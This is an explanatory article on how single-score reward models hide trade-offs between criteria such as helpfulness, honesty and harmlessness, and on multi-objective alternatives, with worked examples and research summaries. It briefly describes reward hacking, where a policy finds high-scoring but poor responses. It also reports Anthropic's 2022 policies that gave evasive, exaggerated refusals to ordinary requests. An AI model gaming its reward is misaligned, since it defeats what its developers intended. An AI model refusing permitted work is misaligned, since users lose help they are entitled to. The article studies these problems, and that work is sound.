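# Single-score and multi-objective reward models: how one number hides trade-offs between quality criteria, and how ArmoRM and related methods try to show them

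## How a reward model turns several criteria into one number

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the quality of the response. Developers of large language models use the score to choose among candidate answers and to further train a language model that has already learned to predict text. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. When the scores are based on people's judgements, this training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

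Most reward models return a scalar reward, a single number for the overall quality of an answer. But people want several things from an answer, and these criteria can conflict. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that has to be helpful, harmless, honest, brief and true to the company's tone, where a helpful explanation may be too long. A single number can therefore rise while one of the criteria behind it gets worse. A multi-objective reward model predicts a separate score for each criterion, before or instead of the single number.

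### From comparisons to scores

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers usually begin with comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, and the recorded judgement is called a preference pair. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that developers work this way because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

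Some annotators review a full conversation before they rate two replies, while users of a commercial chatbot may see two versions side by side and click on one. Some rating scales have five points with a tie in the middle, while others have eight points and no middle, so the annotator must favor one reply. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" for training, so a slight preference and a strong one get the same label. Language models now do much of the comparing in place of humans, and in some domains a program can build the pairs, such as by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

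The step from comparisons to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, A should win 50% of comparisons. If A's score is higher by 1, A should win 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. If it is higher by 2, A should win 88%.

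Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels. For a single pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

where the logarithm is the natural one. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the model is correspondingly larger. Developers average this over the whole set of pairs.

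The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. The formula also leaves out the annotator's reasons, so training raises r(A) in the same way whether the annotator preferred A for its accuracy or its charm.

### How the score shapes the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers change the policy so that its responses score higher. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the aim as maximising the average, over prompts x and responses y, of

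r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces response y, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under a reference model, usually the policy from before this stage. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty is there because a learned reward is only an approximation. A policy that drifts far enough can find responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

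Several algorithms can do this. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy in small steps towards higher reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A response's advantage is how far its score is above or below that average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so it doesn't recover information that the preference labels left out.

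A developer can also use the same number to select among the policy's outputs, without training the policy further. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score.

### A total that rises while honesty falls

Suppose each response gets four scores between 0 and 1, for helpfulness, honesty, safety and style, which together form its score vector. Scalarisation turns this vector into one number, usually by a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a mathematical introduction to planning under uncertainty, describes such linear rules as "by far the most popular" for decision problems with several objectives, and *One Model for All* (2026) notes that the standard multi-objective version of RLHF also uses one.

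In this example with invented figures, helpfulness has a weight of 0.4 and the other criteria have weights of 0.2 each. We compare an old model with its successor on their average scores over a set of test prompts.

| Criterion | Weight | Old model | New model | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.08 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
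| Style | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.03 |
| Weighted sum | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.76 | +0.06 |

The total goes up by 0.06 while honesty drops by 0.25. This is a masked regression: a fall in one criterion that the overall score does not show because other criteria rose. A developer who looks only at 0.70 and 0.76 has no way to tell this successor from one that improved by 0.06 on all four criteria, since that model would also score 0.76. (When the same confusion arises inside a training run it is profile aliasing, which comes up again with GDPO.)

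A weighted sum fixes how large a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. With these weights, a gain of one point in helpfulness offsets a loss of two points in honesty, at every level and for every prompt. If the developer wants that trade, the new model is better. But the ranking depends on the weights. If the weight on honesty rises above roughly 0.35 and the other three shrink in proportion, the old model scores higher. Few people could say with confidence whether honesty deserves a weight of 0.2 or 0.4, and they don't consider the question when nobody has written the weights down.

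Optimisation adds to the problem because the policy increases its reward in whatever way is easiest. Song describes the result as an alignment tax, in which a unified reward favours the criteria that are easy to improve at the expense of the rest. In the example, a gain of 0.25 in style would offset the entire loss of honesty. If polished prose is easier to learn than accuracy, training on the total score will tend to improve polish rather than accuracy.

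### The three places where criteria merge

Criteria can merge in the human label, in the reward model's output, or in the training update that changes the policy. Where they merge determines what can still be recovered about each criterion.

An annotator who has to give one overall verdict merges the criteria in the label itself. If one response is more helpful and the other more honest, the annotator has to weigh the two qualities against each other. The weights may differ between annotators, and the data doesn't record them. Written instructions can steer the choice, such as the pages of guidance on helpful, truthful and harmless answers that OpenAI gave the annotators for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. But the label still doesn't show which criterion decided it. Lambert adds that the label also reflects the annotator's culture and psychology, the design of the interface and the framing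 of the question. For such a pair, no later step can recover the separate judgements, however elaborate the reward model.

Criteria can also stay separate in the data and be combined in the reward model's output. Annotators may have scored honesty and helpfulness separately, or the model may compute a score for each internally, and a rule then combines the scores into one number. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, combines its scores using weights that depend on the prompt. Anyone with access to the model can avoid losing the separate scores by logging them before they are combined, and can also examine or change the rule.

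In the third arrangement, the training algorithm receives several separate rewards and adds them up to compute one advantage for each response. A developer who charts each criterion may well notice that honesty is falling, but the update still depends on the sum. Song points out that when the evaluation distinguishes helpfulness from safety but the training signal does not, the policy has to optimise one fixed trade-off between them.

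A pipeline can merge criteria at more than one of these places. Separate heads (final layers that each compute one score from a model's internal features) do little to isolate honesty if every head was trained on overall preferences that already combined honesty with other criteria.

### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Changing the weights does not always solve the problem. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions that make this precise. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front. The same definitions apply to single responses. Neither model in the table dominates the other, so someone has to decide how much weight to give honesty before the scores can be used to choose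 between them.

Consider three possible responses, with scores for helpfulness and safety of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). The first is as helpful as possible and entirely unsafe, the second is safe and useless, and the third is moderate on both. None of them dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front. Let the weight on helpfulness be w and the weight on safety 1 − w. The totals are then

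- w for (1, 0)
- 1 − w for (0, 1)
- 0.45 for (0.45, 0.45), whatever w is

The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the balanced response loses at every setting of the weights, even though many people would choose it.

On a graph, the balanced response lies slightly below the straight line between the two extreme ones, in a dent in the front. Choosing by weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight edge in from the upper right until it touches a point, so this method cannot pick a response in a dent. A response at (0.55, 0.55) would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses a standard theorem of convex geometry to show that, in general, a weighted sum can recover the parts of the front that bulge outwards but not those that curve inwards. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) warns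 that large regions of the front may stay out of reach when language models train on weighted sums.

However, a policy that gives the first response half of the time and the second the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both criteria than (0.45, 0.45). According to Qiu and colleagues, weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies if a policy must always act the same way in the same situation. They cite an earlier result that if policies may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy can be reached with some choice of weights. Language models sample their responses, so the dent is probably less of an obstacle for average scores than the papers on alignment suggest. But the better average does little for a user, who still gets either a useless answer or an unsafe one, and it doesn't help in best-of-n selection, which has to return a single response.

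Even with randomisation, the weights give poor control over the policy. At w = 0.5, every mixture of the two extremes has the same total, and the slightest change in w moves the policy entirely to one extreme. Qiu and colleagues describe weighted-sum solutions as less controllable for this sort of reason, and prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation. This rule multiplies each criterion's shortfall from its best attainable value by the criterion's weight, then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights and a best value of 1 on both criteria, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for the extreme responses and 0.275 for the balanced one, so the balanced response wins. Multiplying the scores together, an option that Paunova lists, gives the same winner because a zero on either criterion makes the product zero.

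Both rules still produce one number. The problem with the balanced response comes from adding the scores, and combining them into one number in a different way fixes it.

### Whether one scalar is enough

Researchers in reinforcement learning have debated more generally whether a single reward number is enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities arise because they help an agent maximise reward. For example, a squirrel needs perception, memory and planning to minimise its hunger, and in their view none of these abilities needs a separate objective. They address competing goals only briefly, saying that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

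Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that weighted combinations restrict the solutions a system can find, for the reason just given. They add that some preferences do not fit into any scalar. For example, no single number on a continuous scale can express a strict order of priority in which honesty always comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. They also argue that a system that has learned only from a total has no basis for adapting when priorities change, whereas one that has learned about each component can adjust almost at once. Separate objectives also let people ask which trade-off the system made when something goes wrong, and what a different one would have produced. They reject the argument that scalar reward is the general case, because a single reward is just a vector of length one.

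Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take up a neighbouring claim, that a scalar reward can express every goal, and work out exactly when it holds. Their starting point is the classical theory of rational choice by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes there is a verdict, even if the verdict is indifference.
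- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is better.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse outcome there is always some gamble exactly as good as a given outcome in the middle.

A fifth condition, on how the value of later events carries over to earlier ones, allows reward to be assigned at each step. The first four conditions matter most for a reward model that scores a finished response, because it takes the whole exchange as input.

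Goals with a hard limit can violate the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options in the same proportion with a third should not change which one is preferred. Suppose the goal is to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average safety margin at or above zero. Option A has helpfulness 1 and margin 0. Option B has helpfulness 3 and margin −1, so it is not allowed, and A is preferred. Now mix each of them half and half with option C, which has helpfulness 0 and margin +1. The mixture with A has helpfulness 0.5. The mixture with B has helpfulness 1.5 and margin 0, so it is allowed, and it is now preferred. Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that such goals do not always fit a scalar reward.

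Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness rules out values that a person cannot compare at all, as some philosophers believe is true of happiness and justice. They do not reject scalar reward for this reason, but they want designers to know what they give up by using it. The interface for collecting preference data more or less imposes completeness, because annotators must pick a side if there is no tie button, and a tie button does not distinguish "equally good" from "not comparable". Lambert thinks essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, because people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular when the task is complex.

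For reward models, the practical arguments of Vamplew and colleagues seem stronger than the claim that scalars fail in principle. A system eventually needs a final ranking, because best-of-n selection has to return one response and a training step has to make some responses more likely than others. Any consistent ranking of a finite set of candidates is equivalent to giving each a number. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge in a companion post that their preferred kind of agent also turns the vector of rewards into a scalar. It does this internally, after receiving the separate rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning combines them before the agent receives the reward.

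Ranking models therefore doesn't require discarding the scores behind the ranking. A developer who keeps the vectors from the table can rank models by the weighted sum and still refuse any release in which honesty drops by more than 0.05. If the company later changes honesty's weight to 0.4, the developer can use the stored scores to calculate new totals of about 0.73 for the old model and 0.71 for the new one, without collecting new labels. Neither step is possible with only the original totals of 0.70 and 0.76.

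Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that multi-objective methods generally need more computation, and Paunova estimates that labelling each criterion costs two to three times as much as labelling overall preferences. These methods also depend on people being able to judge the criteria separately, which Paunova doubts for broad qualities such as how engaging a response is.

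## One model for helpfulness and harmlessness: the Anthropic preference data

Anthropic trained an early reward model that merged two criteria into one score. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a single reward model on both. The public version of the data, known as HH-RLHF, keeps the two sets apart, so other researchers can train models on either one and see what changes when the sets are mixed.

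### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

Paid workers held open-ended conversations with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked one. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or help with a piece of text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (known as red-teaming), for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse of the two.

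Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers judged a sample of the pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. They didn't collect a separate dataset for honesty but treated it as part of helpfulness, telling workers that lying isn't helpful. Even so, workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

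The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness, so the full collection has nearly three times as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones.

To measure how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of the two kinds of data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind had accuracy far below the 50% expected by chance on the other, which means they tended to prefer the reply marked as worse. For example, a model trained only on helpfulness gives high scores to good advice on robbing a bank, which the red-teaming workers had marked as the worse reply.

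Models trained on a mixture of the data did reasonably well on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight on the harmlessness comparisons by ten, a model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% in helpfulness accuracy, while the 52-billion-parameter model lost 1.5%. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can score each kind by its own standard.

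At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how easily a policy can get a high harmlessness reward. Replying "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, so the policy only has to learn to recognise such prompts, whereas being helpful takes more skill. When the researchers split the reward by type of prompt, harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the range in the reward model's data, while helpfulness scores were in the ordinary range.

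The red-teaming task made this worse. Workers continued each conversation with the more harmful reply, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few good replies to harmful requests, such as ones that explain the danger and try to dissuade the user. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the evasiveness by using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage.

These findings are about models from 2022, and Anthropic soon tried another approach. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes assistants trained first on the helpfulness comparisons alone, then trained to be harmless using feedback from an AI system. Models trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness served only as baselines.

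### Weights that nobody chose

A Bradley-Terry model has no input for the criterion behind a label. Suppose that a share q of the labels for a certain kind of pair concerns helpfulness and the rest concerns harmlessness. The model can only fit the combined rate at which response A wins:

P(A over B) = q · P_help(A over B) + (1 − q) · P_harm(A over B)

The score gap that fits this rate is r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P)).

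In an invented example, judges compare a full answer to a risky question with a refusal. 90% of helpfulness judges prefer the full answer, but only 20% of harmlessness judges do. If 73% of the labels concern helpfulness, as in Anthropic's full collection, the full answer wins 71% of comparisons and scores 0.90 higher than the refusal. If only 27% do, it wins 39% and scores 0.45 lower. The two scores are equal when 43% of the labels concern helpfulness. The share of comparisons for each criterion therefore acts as its weight, and a developer who adds more red-teaming data changes the weights, perhaps without intending to.

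The effect is milder in Anthropic's actual data, because most prompts make clear which half they come from. Requests for a recipe are in the helpfulness half and requests for help with a robbery are in the harmlessness half, so the model can learn which standard applies. The averaging matters most for prompts that could belong to either half.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of the problem. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. It may be the criterion that the annotator applied, the annotator's identity, or a passing lapse of judgement. Their main theorem says that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats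 another response drawn from the same set. (A response compared with itself counts as a half.)

One of their proofs contains a small example. Three groups of labels reflect different values for responses A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 60% of labels | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value in 30% of labels | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value in 10% of labels | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
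| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Response A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.57. Response B beats A in 40% of comparisons and C in 90%, so its count is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.60. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although A has by far the highest average value and wins a majority against each rival. If we remove C from the data, A ranks first, with 0.55 against 0.45 for B. The ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the annotators compared.

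The Borda count also doesn't reflect how strong preferences are, since slight and strong ones get the same label. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose mostly wealthy users would rather not read about grants for poor students. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave out the grants, because the users who find them slightly annoying outnumber those who would benefit greatly.

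Fitting the model better cannot fix this in general. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth +3 to half of the annotators and −1 to the rest, so B is better on average. Now suppose B is instead worth +1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it is worse on average. B wins half of the comparisons in both cases, so no algorithm that uses only comparisons can distinguish them.

The theorem describes an idealised case with unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all responses and a reward model flexible enough to fit anything. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. The two rankings can differ when the disagreement is concentrated on certain responses, as with helpful answers to harmful requests.

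### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues respond by having the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each response. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that an annotator prefers A becomes

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread suggests that labels for responses of this kind disagree for reasons that the text does not reveal.

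A developer can then rank responses cautiously by the low end of their score ranges. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the 1st percentile, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal ranks higher by the 1st percentile, with −0.20 against −1.33.

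They tested this with reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. A model trained on the original data could predict the criterion from the prompt, so they had another language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the unsafe response higher.

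| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

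Predicting a spread helps only if the developer also scores cautiously. Otherwise, both new versions have a higher jailbreak rate than the standard model. The best cautious version roughly halves the standard model's rate, from about 47 of the 187 pairs to 25, but loses two points of helpfulness accuracy. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the reward model's choices and did not train a policy on them. They had also relabelled the data so that the prompt no longer revealed the criterion, which means the standard model's 25.1% rate overstates how much mixing the two criteria would hurt a model trained on Anthropic's original labels.

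The method also measures the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves account for, and a low share is a warning sign. In the version with a mean and deviation, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the version with ten scores, the corresponding shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 was the result for combined data in one version and for harmlessness data alone in the other, a developer needs a single-criterion dataset for comparison to judge whether a share is low.

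The spread also doesn't show which criterion caused it. Annotators may have disagreed about safety or about taste, and cautious scoring penalises the response either way. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who knows which criterion each label concerns could train separate helpfulness and safety models and combine them explicitly, as Meta did for Llama 2. Their own method is for data where nobody recorded the criterion.

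### Conflict inside small reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (June 2026), Tanwar and Atanasova examined how mixed training affects the inside of a reward model. They started from six small language models, three from the SmolLM2 family and three from the older GPT-2 family. They trained separate versions of each on Anthropic's helpfulness data, on its harmlessness data and on both, with three random seeds, which produced 54 reward models. The mixed models were trained on all the comparisons used for the single-objective models, so a shortage of data cannot explain their weaknesses.

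The tests came from three public benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, in which a reward model has to give the best of two or more responses the highest score. Tanwar and Atanasova counted chat and reasoning tests under helpfulness and safety tests under harmlessness. They then defined retention:

retention = (items that a specialist and the mixed model both get right) / (items that at least one specialist gets right)

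If the specialists between them get 90 items right and the mixed model gets 54 of those, retention is 0.6.

Mean retention was 0.567 on the helpfulness tests and 0.6225 on the harmlessness tests. It was far higher on ordinary instruction-following, at 0.93 on the easy part of the AlpacaEval test and 0.96 on the hard part. It fell to around 0.24 on some adversarial parts of LLMBar, where one response looks better but fails to follow the instruction. Even when a mixed model ranked the responses correctly, its scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores, so the reward signal was weaker.

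Low retention sounds like a large loss, but the specialists set an odd standard. XSTest, one of the safety tests, contains harmful prompts that a model should refuse and harmless ones that merely sound alarming. These are the average accuracies:

| XSTest | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Should respond | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

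One specialist nearly always favours an answer and the other nearly always favours a refusal. At least one of them is right on almost every item, so retention is close to the mixed model's own accuracy (0.86 and 0.68 on these two tests). Averaged over both rows, the mixed model is right 75% of the time and each specialist about half the time. The mixed model is clearly the best of the three here for practical use.

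On the four adversarial parts of LLMBar, the harmlessness models scored 64% to 74% and the helpfulness models 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a model more robust against answers that are only superficially helpful. But the harmlessness models scored 18% and 16% on easy and hard AlpacaEval, where the better-looking answer usually is better, so they may have learned simply to prefer the less impressive answer. That would fit the worse-than-chance results that Bai and colleagues found four years earlier.

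Tanwar and Atanasova then looked at individual neurons, the units whose activations carry information through the model. For each criterion, they ablated (set to zero) the tenth of neurons with the highest average activation on the matching data. In the harmlessness models, this cut accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness models, accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tests and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tests. Ablating the mixed models' own most active neurons cut their accuracy by 6 points on helpfulness and 13 on harmlessness.

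The gains alone are weak evidence for Tanwar and Atanasova's interpretation that neurons serving one criterion suppress the other. A damaged model that guesses more often would show the same pattern. On tests with two options, where guessing scores 50%, nearly every figure for the specialists moved towards 50%. The harmlessness models fell from 99% to 71% on prompts they should refuse, and rose from 6% to 33% on prompts they should answer.

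The evidence on shared neurons is more informative. The neurons selected for helpfulness and for harmlessness overlapped by about 50% (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 30% when the same number of neurons per layer was selected at random. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, whereas ablating the neurons specific to one criterion never lowered scores by more than about 1.2. At 50% overlap, the shared group is roughly twice the size of either specific group, but this difference is too small to explain the larger drops in score.

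To see what the shared neurons do, the researchers copied their activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if both sets of activations moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, against +0.375 for randomly chosen ones, so activations from the two specialists tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions. On helpfulness tests the averages differed little, at −0.04 for the shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones. The study therefore supports a conflict within shared neurons for judgements about safety, but leaves open whether there is one for other judgements.

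The main uncertainty is whether reward models with tens of billions of parameters have the same conflict to the same degree. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of Anthropic's largest in 2022. On validation data from HH-RLHF, the mixed SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters reached 64.4%, while its specialists reached between 70% and 71% on their own halves. At 1.7 billion parameters, the mixed model reached 73.2% and the specialists about 74%, so the gap had nearly closed, as the results of Bai and colleagues would suggest. However, the large version of GPT-2 still had a wide gap, and ablation barely affected that model.

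Relying on one dataset is another reason for doubt. The two halves of HH-RLHF differ in their prompts and the direction of the conversations as well as in the criterion, so some of the selected neurons may respond mainly to the kind of conversation rather than to helpfulness or harm.

### Whether the limit lies in the prompts

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the training data. They argue that most prompts in preference datasets call for only one criterion, which limits how well any response can do on the others. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions leaves little room for an answer that is both safe and helpful.

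Huang and colleagues first checked whether more sampling would help. A language model answered each prompt 16, 32 or 64 times, and other models graded the answers. On safety prompts, more than 30% of the answers received the lowest of five helpfulness grades, and extra samples did not raise the upper end of the grades. On helpfulness prompts, the share of answers with the top two grades changed by less than 2%. They therefore blame the prompts rather than the number of samples.

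Next they trained policies with DPO on pairs chosen from these answers. When they trained for the two criteria one after the other, with 16 samples per prompt, the policy gave harmless answers 99.8% of the time, but its helpfulness win rate fell to 39.6%, from a baseline of 50% for the starting model. Training for both at once gave harmless answers 99.5% of the time and a helpfulness win rate of 54.4%, and using 64 samples did no better.

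Their remedy, called MORA, rewrites the prompts. It selects prompts on which the policy earns little reward for one criterion and has a language model merge each with a request that calls for that criterion. The policy then answers several versions of the merged prompt. MORA keeps a version only if some answers to it meet the requirements on the other criteria and some fail. It pairs the best passing answer with the worst failing one for training. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.6% when they train for the criteria together.

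Their own results weaken the stronger claim that the prompt sets the upper limit. With 16 samples per prompt from the same sources, training for both criteria at once instead of in sequence raised the helpfulness win rate by about 15 points. Their selection rule may also lower helpfulness, because whenever a prompt produced both safe and unsafe answers, the rule chose a safe answer as the preferred one and an unsafe answer as the rejected one. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, larger reward models handled the same comparisons better, so part of the limit comes from the model.

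Still, the data explanation fits Anthropic's evasive policies well, because the red-teaming comparisons contained so few good replies to harmful requests. It may also account for some of the conflict between neurons. Tanwar and Atanasova trained on two sets of prompts that reward nearly opposite behaviour, with few examples that require one response to satisfy both criteria. A reward model could learn opposing uses for the same neurons from such data, particularly if it is small. Huang and colleagues tested policies, not reward models, so their results cannot settle this. Retraining the 54 reward models on merged prompts would test it directly. If the activations from the two specialists then stopped pushing the mixed model in opposite directions, the split in the data would be the more likely cause.

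## Overall ratings that overlook factual errors and favour length

Anthropic's data records which task each comparison came from, but most preference data records only that an annotator preferred one response or gave it a 4 instead of a 3. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what affects these judgments by having one group of people rate the overall quality of responses and another group check the same responses for specific errors.

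### Which errors lower an overall rating

The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from existing datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The other group answered yes-or-no questions about ten types of error, such as refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, false statements and misrepresentations of information from the prompt.

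The researchers then used a Lasso regression to predict the overall score from the errors. This method gives each error a weight, which estimates how far the score drops when that error is present, and sets the weights of uninformative errors to zero. Refusal lowered the score by far the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. Four of the ten error types, including harmful content, had zero weight, but they were so rare in these responses that the result is weak evidence about whether annotators care about them.

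Factual errors probably get little weight partly because annotators have to look up a claim to check it, while a refusal is obvious at a glance. Annotators also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). The researchers could estimate the weights only because they had paid a second group to label the errors.

Asking annotators about each criterion doesn't fully separate their judgements, though. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different prompt. Changing the prompt makes a response irrelevant but doesn't affect whether its facts are true, and the instructions told annotators to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Annotators still marked these responses as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. The researchers suspect that people form a general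 impression that influences their answers about each type of error.

Working through the list of errors also influenced people's overall scores, which followed the errors more closely than the scores from people who had never seen the list. A developer who can collect only one overall label per response might therefore get a better one by having annotators check the facts first.

### How an assertive tone hides errors

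In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the responses. Hidden instructions told the models to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 responses themselves. These are the shares of responses in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

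| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers and researchers ranked the tones in opposite orders for accuracy. The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers rated the cautious responses least accurate, even though these tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

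The researchers' own ranking is less certain than the gap between their ratings and the crowdworkers'. Their 300 responses covered five sets of instructions, including two that varied the complexity of the language. If they divided the sample about evenly, each error rate is based on roughly 60 responses, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three responses. They also acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between the 2.2% error rate crowdworkers reported and the 24.6% the researchers found is hard to attribute to chance.

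This problem also affects multi-objective reward models. A separate accuracy score trained on the crowdworkers' labels would partly reward an assertive tone.

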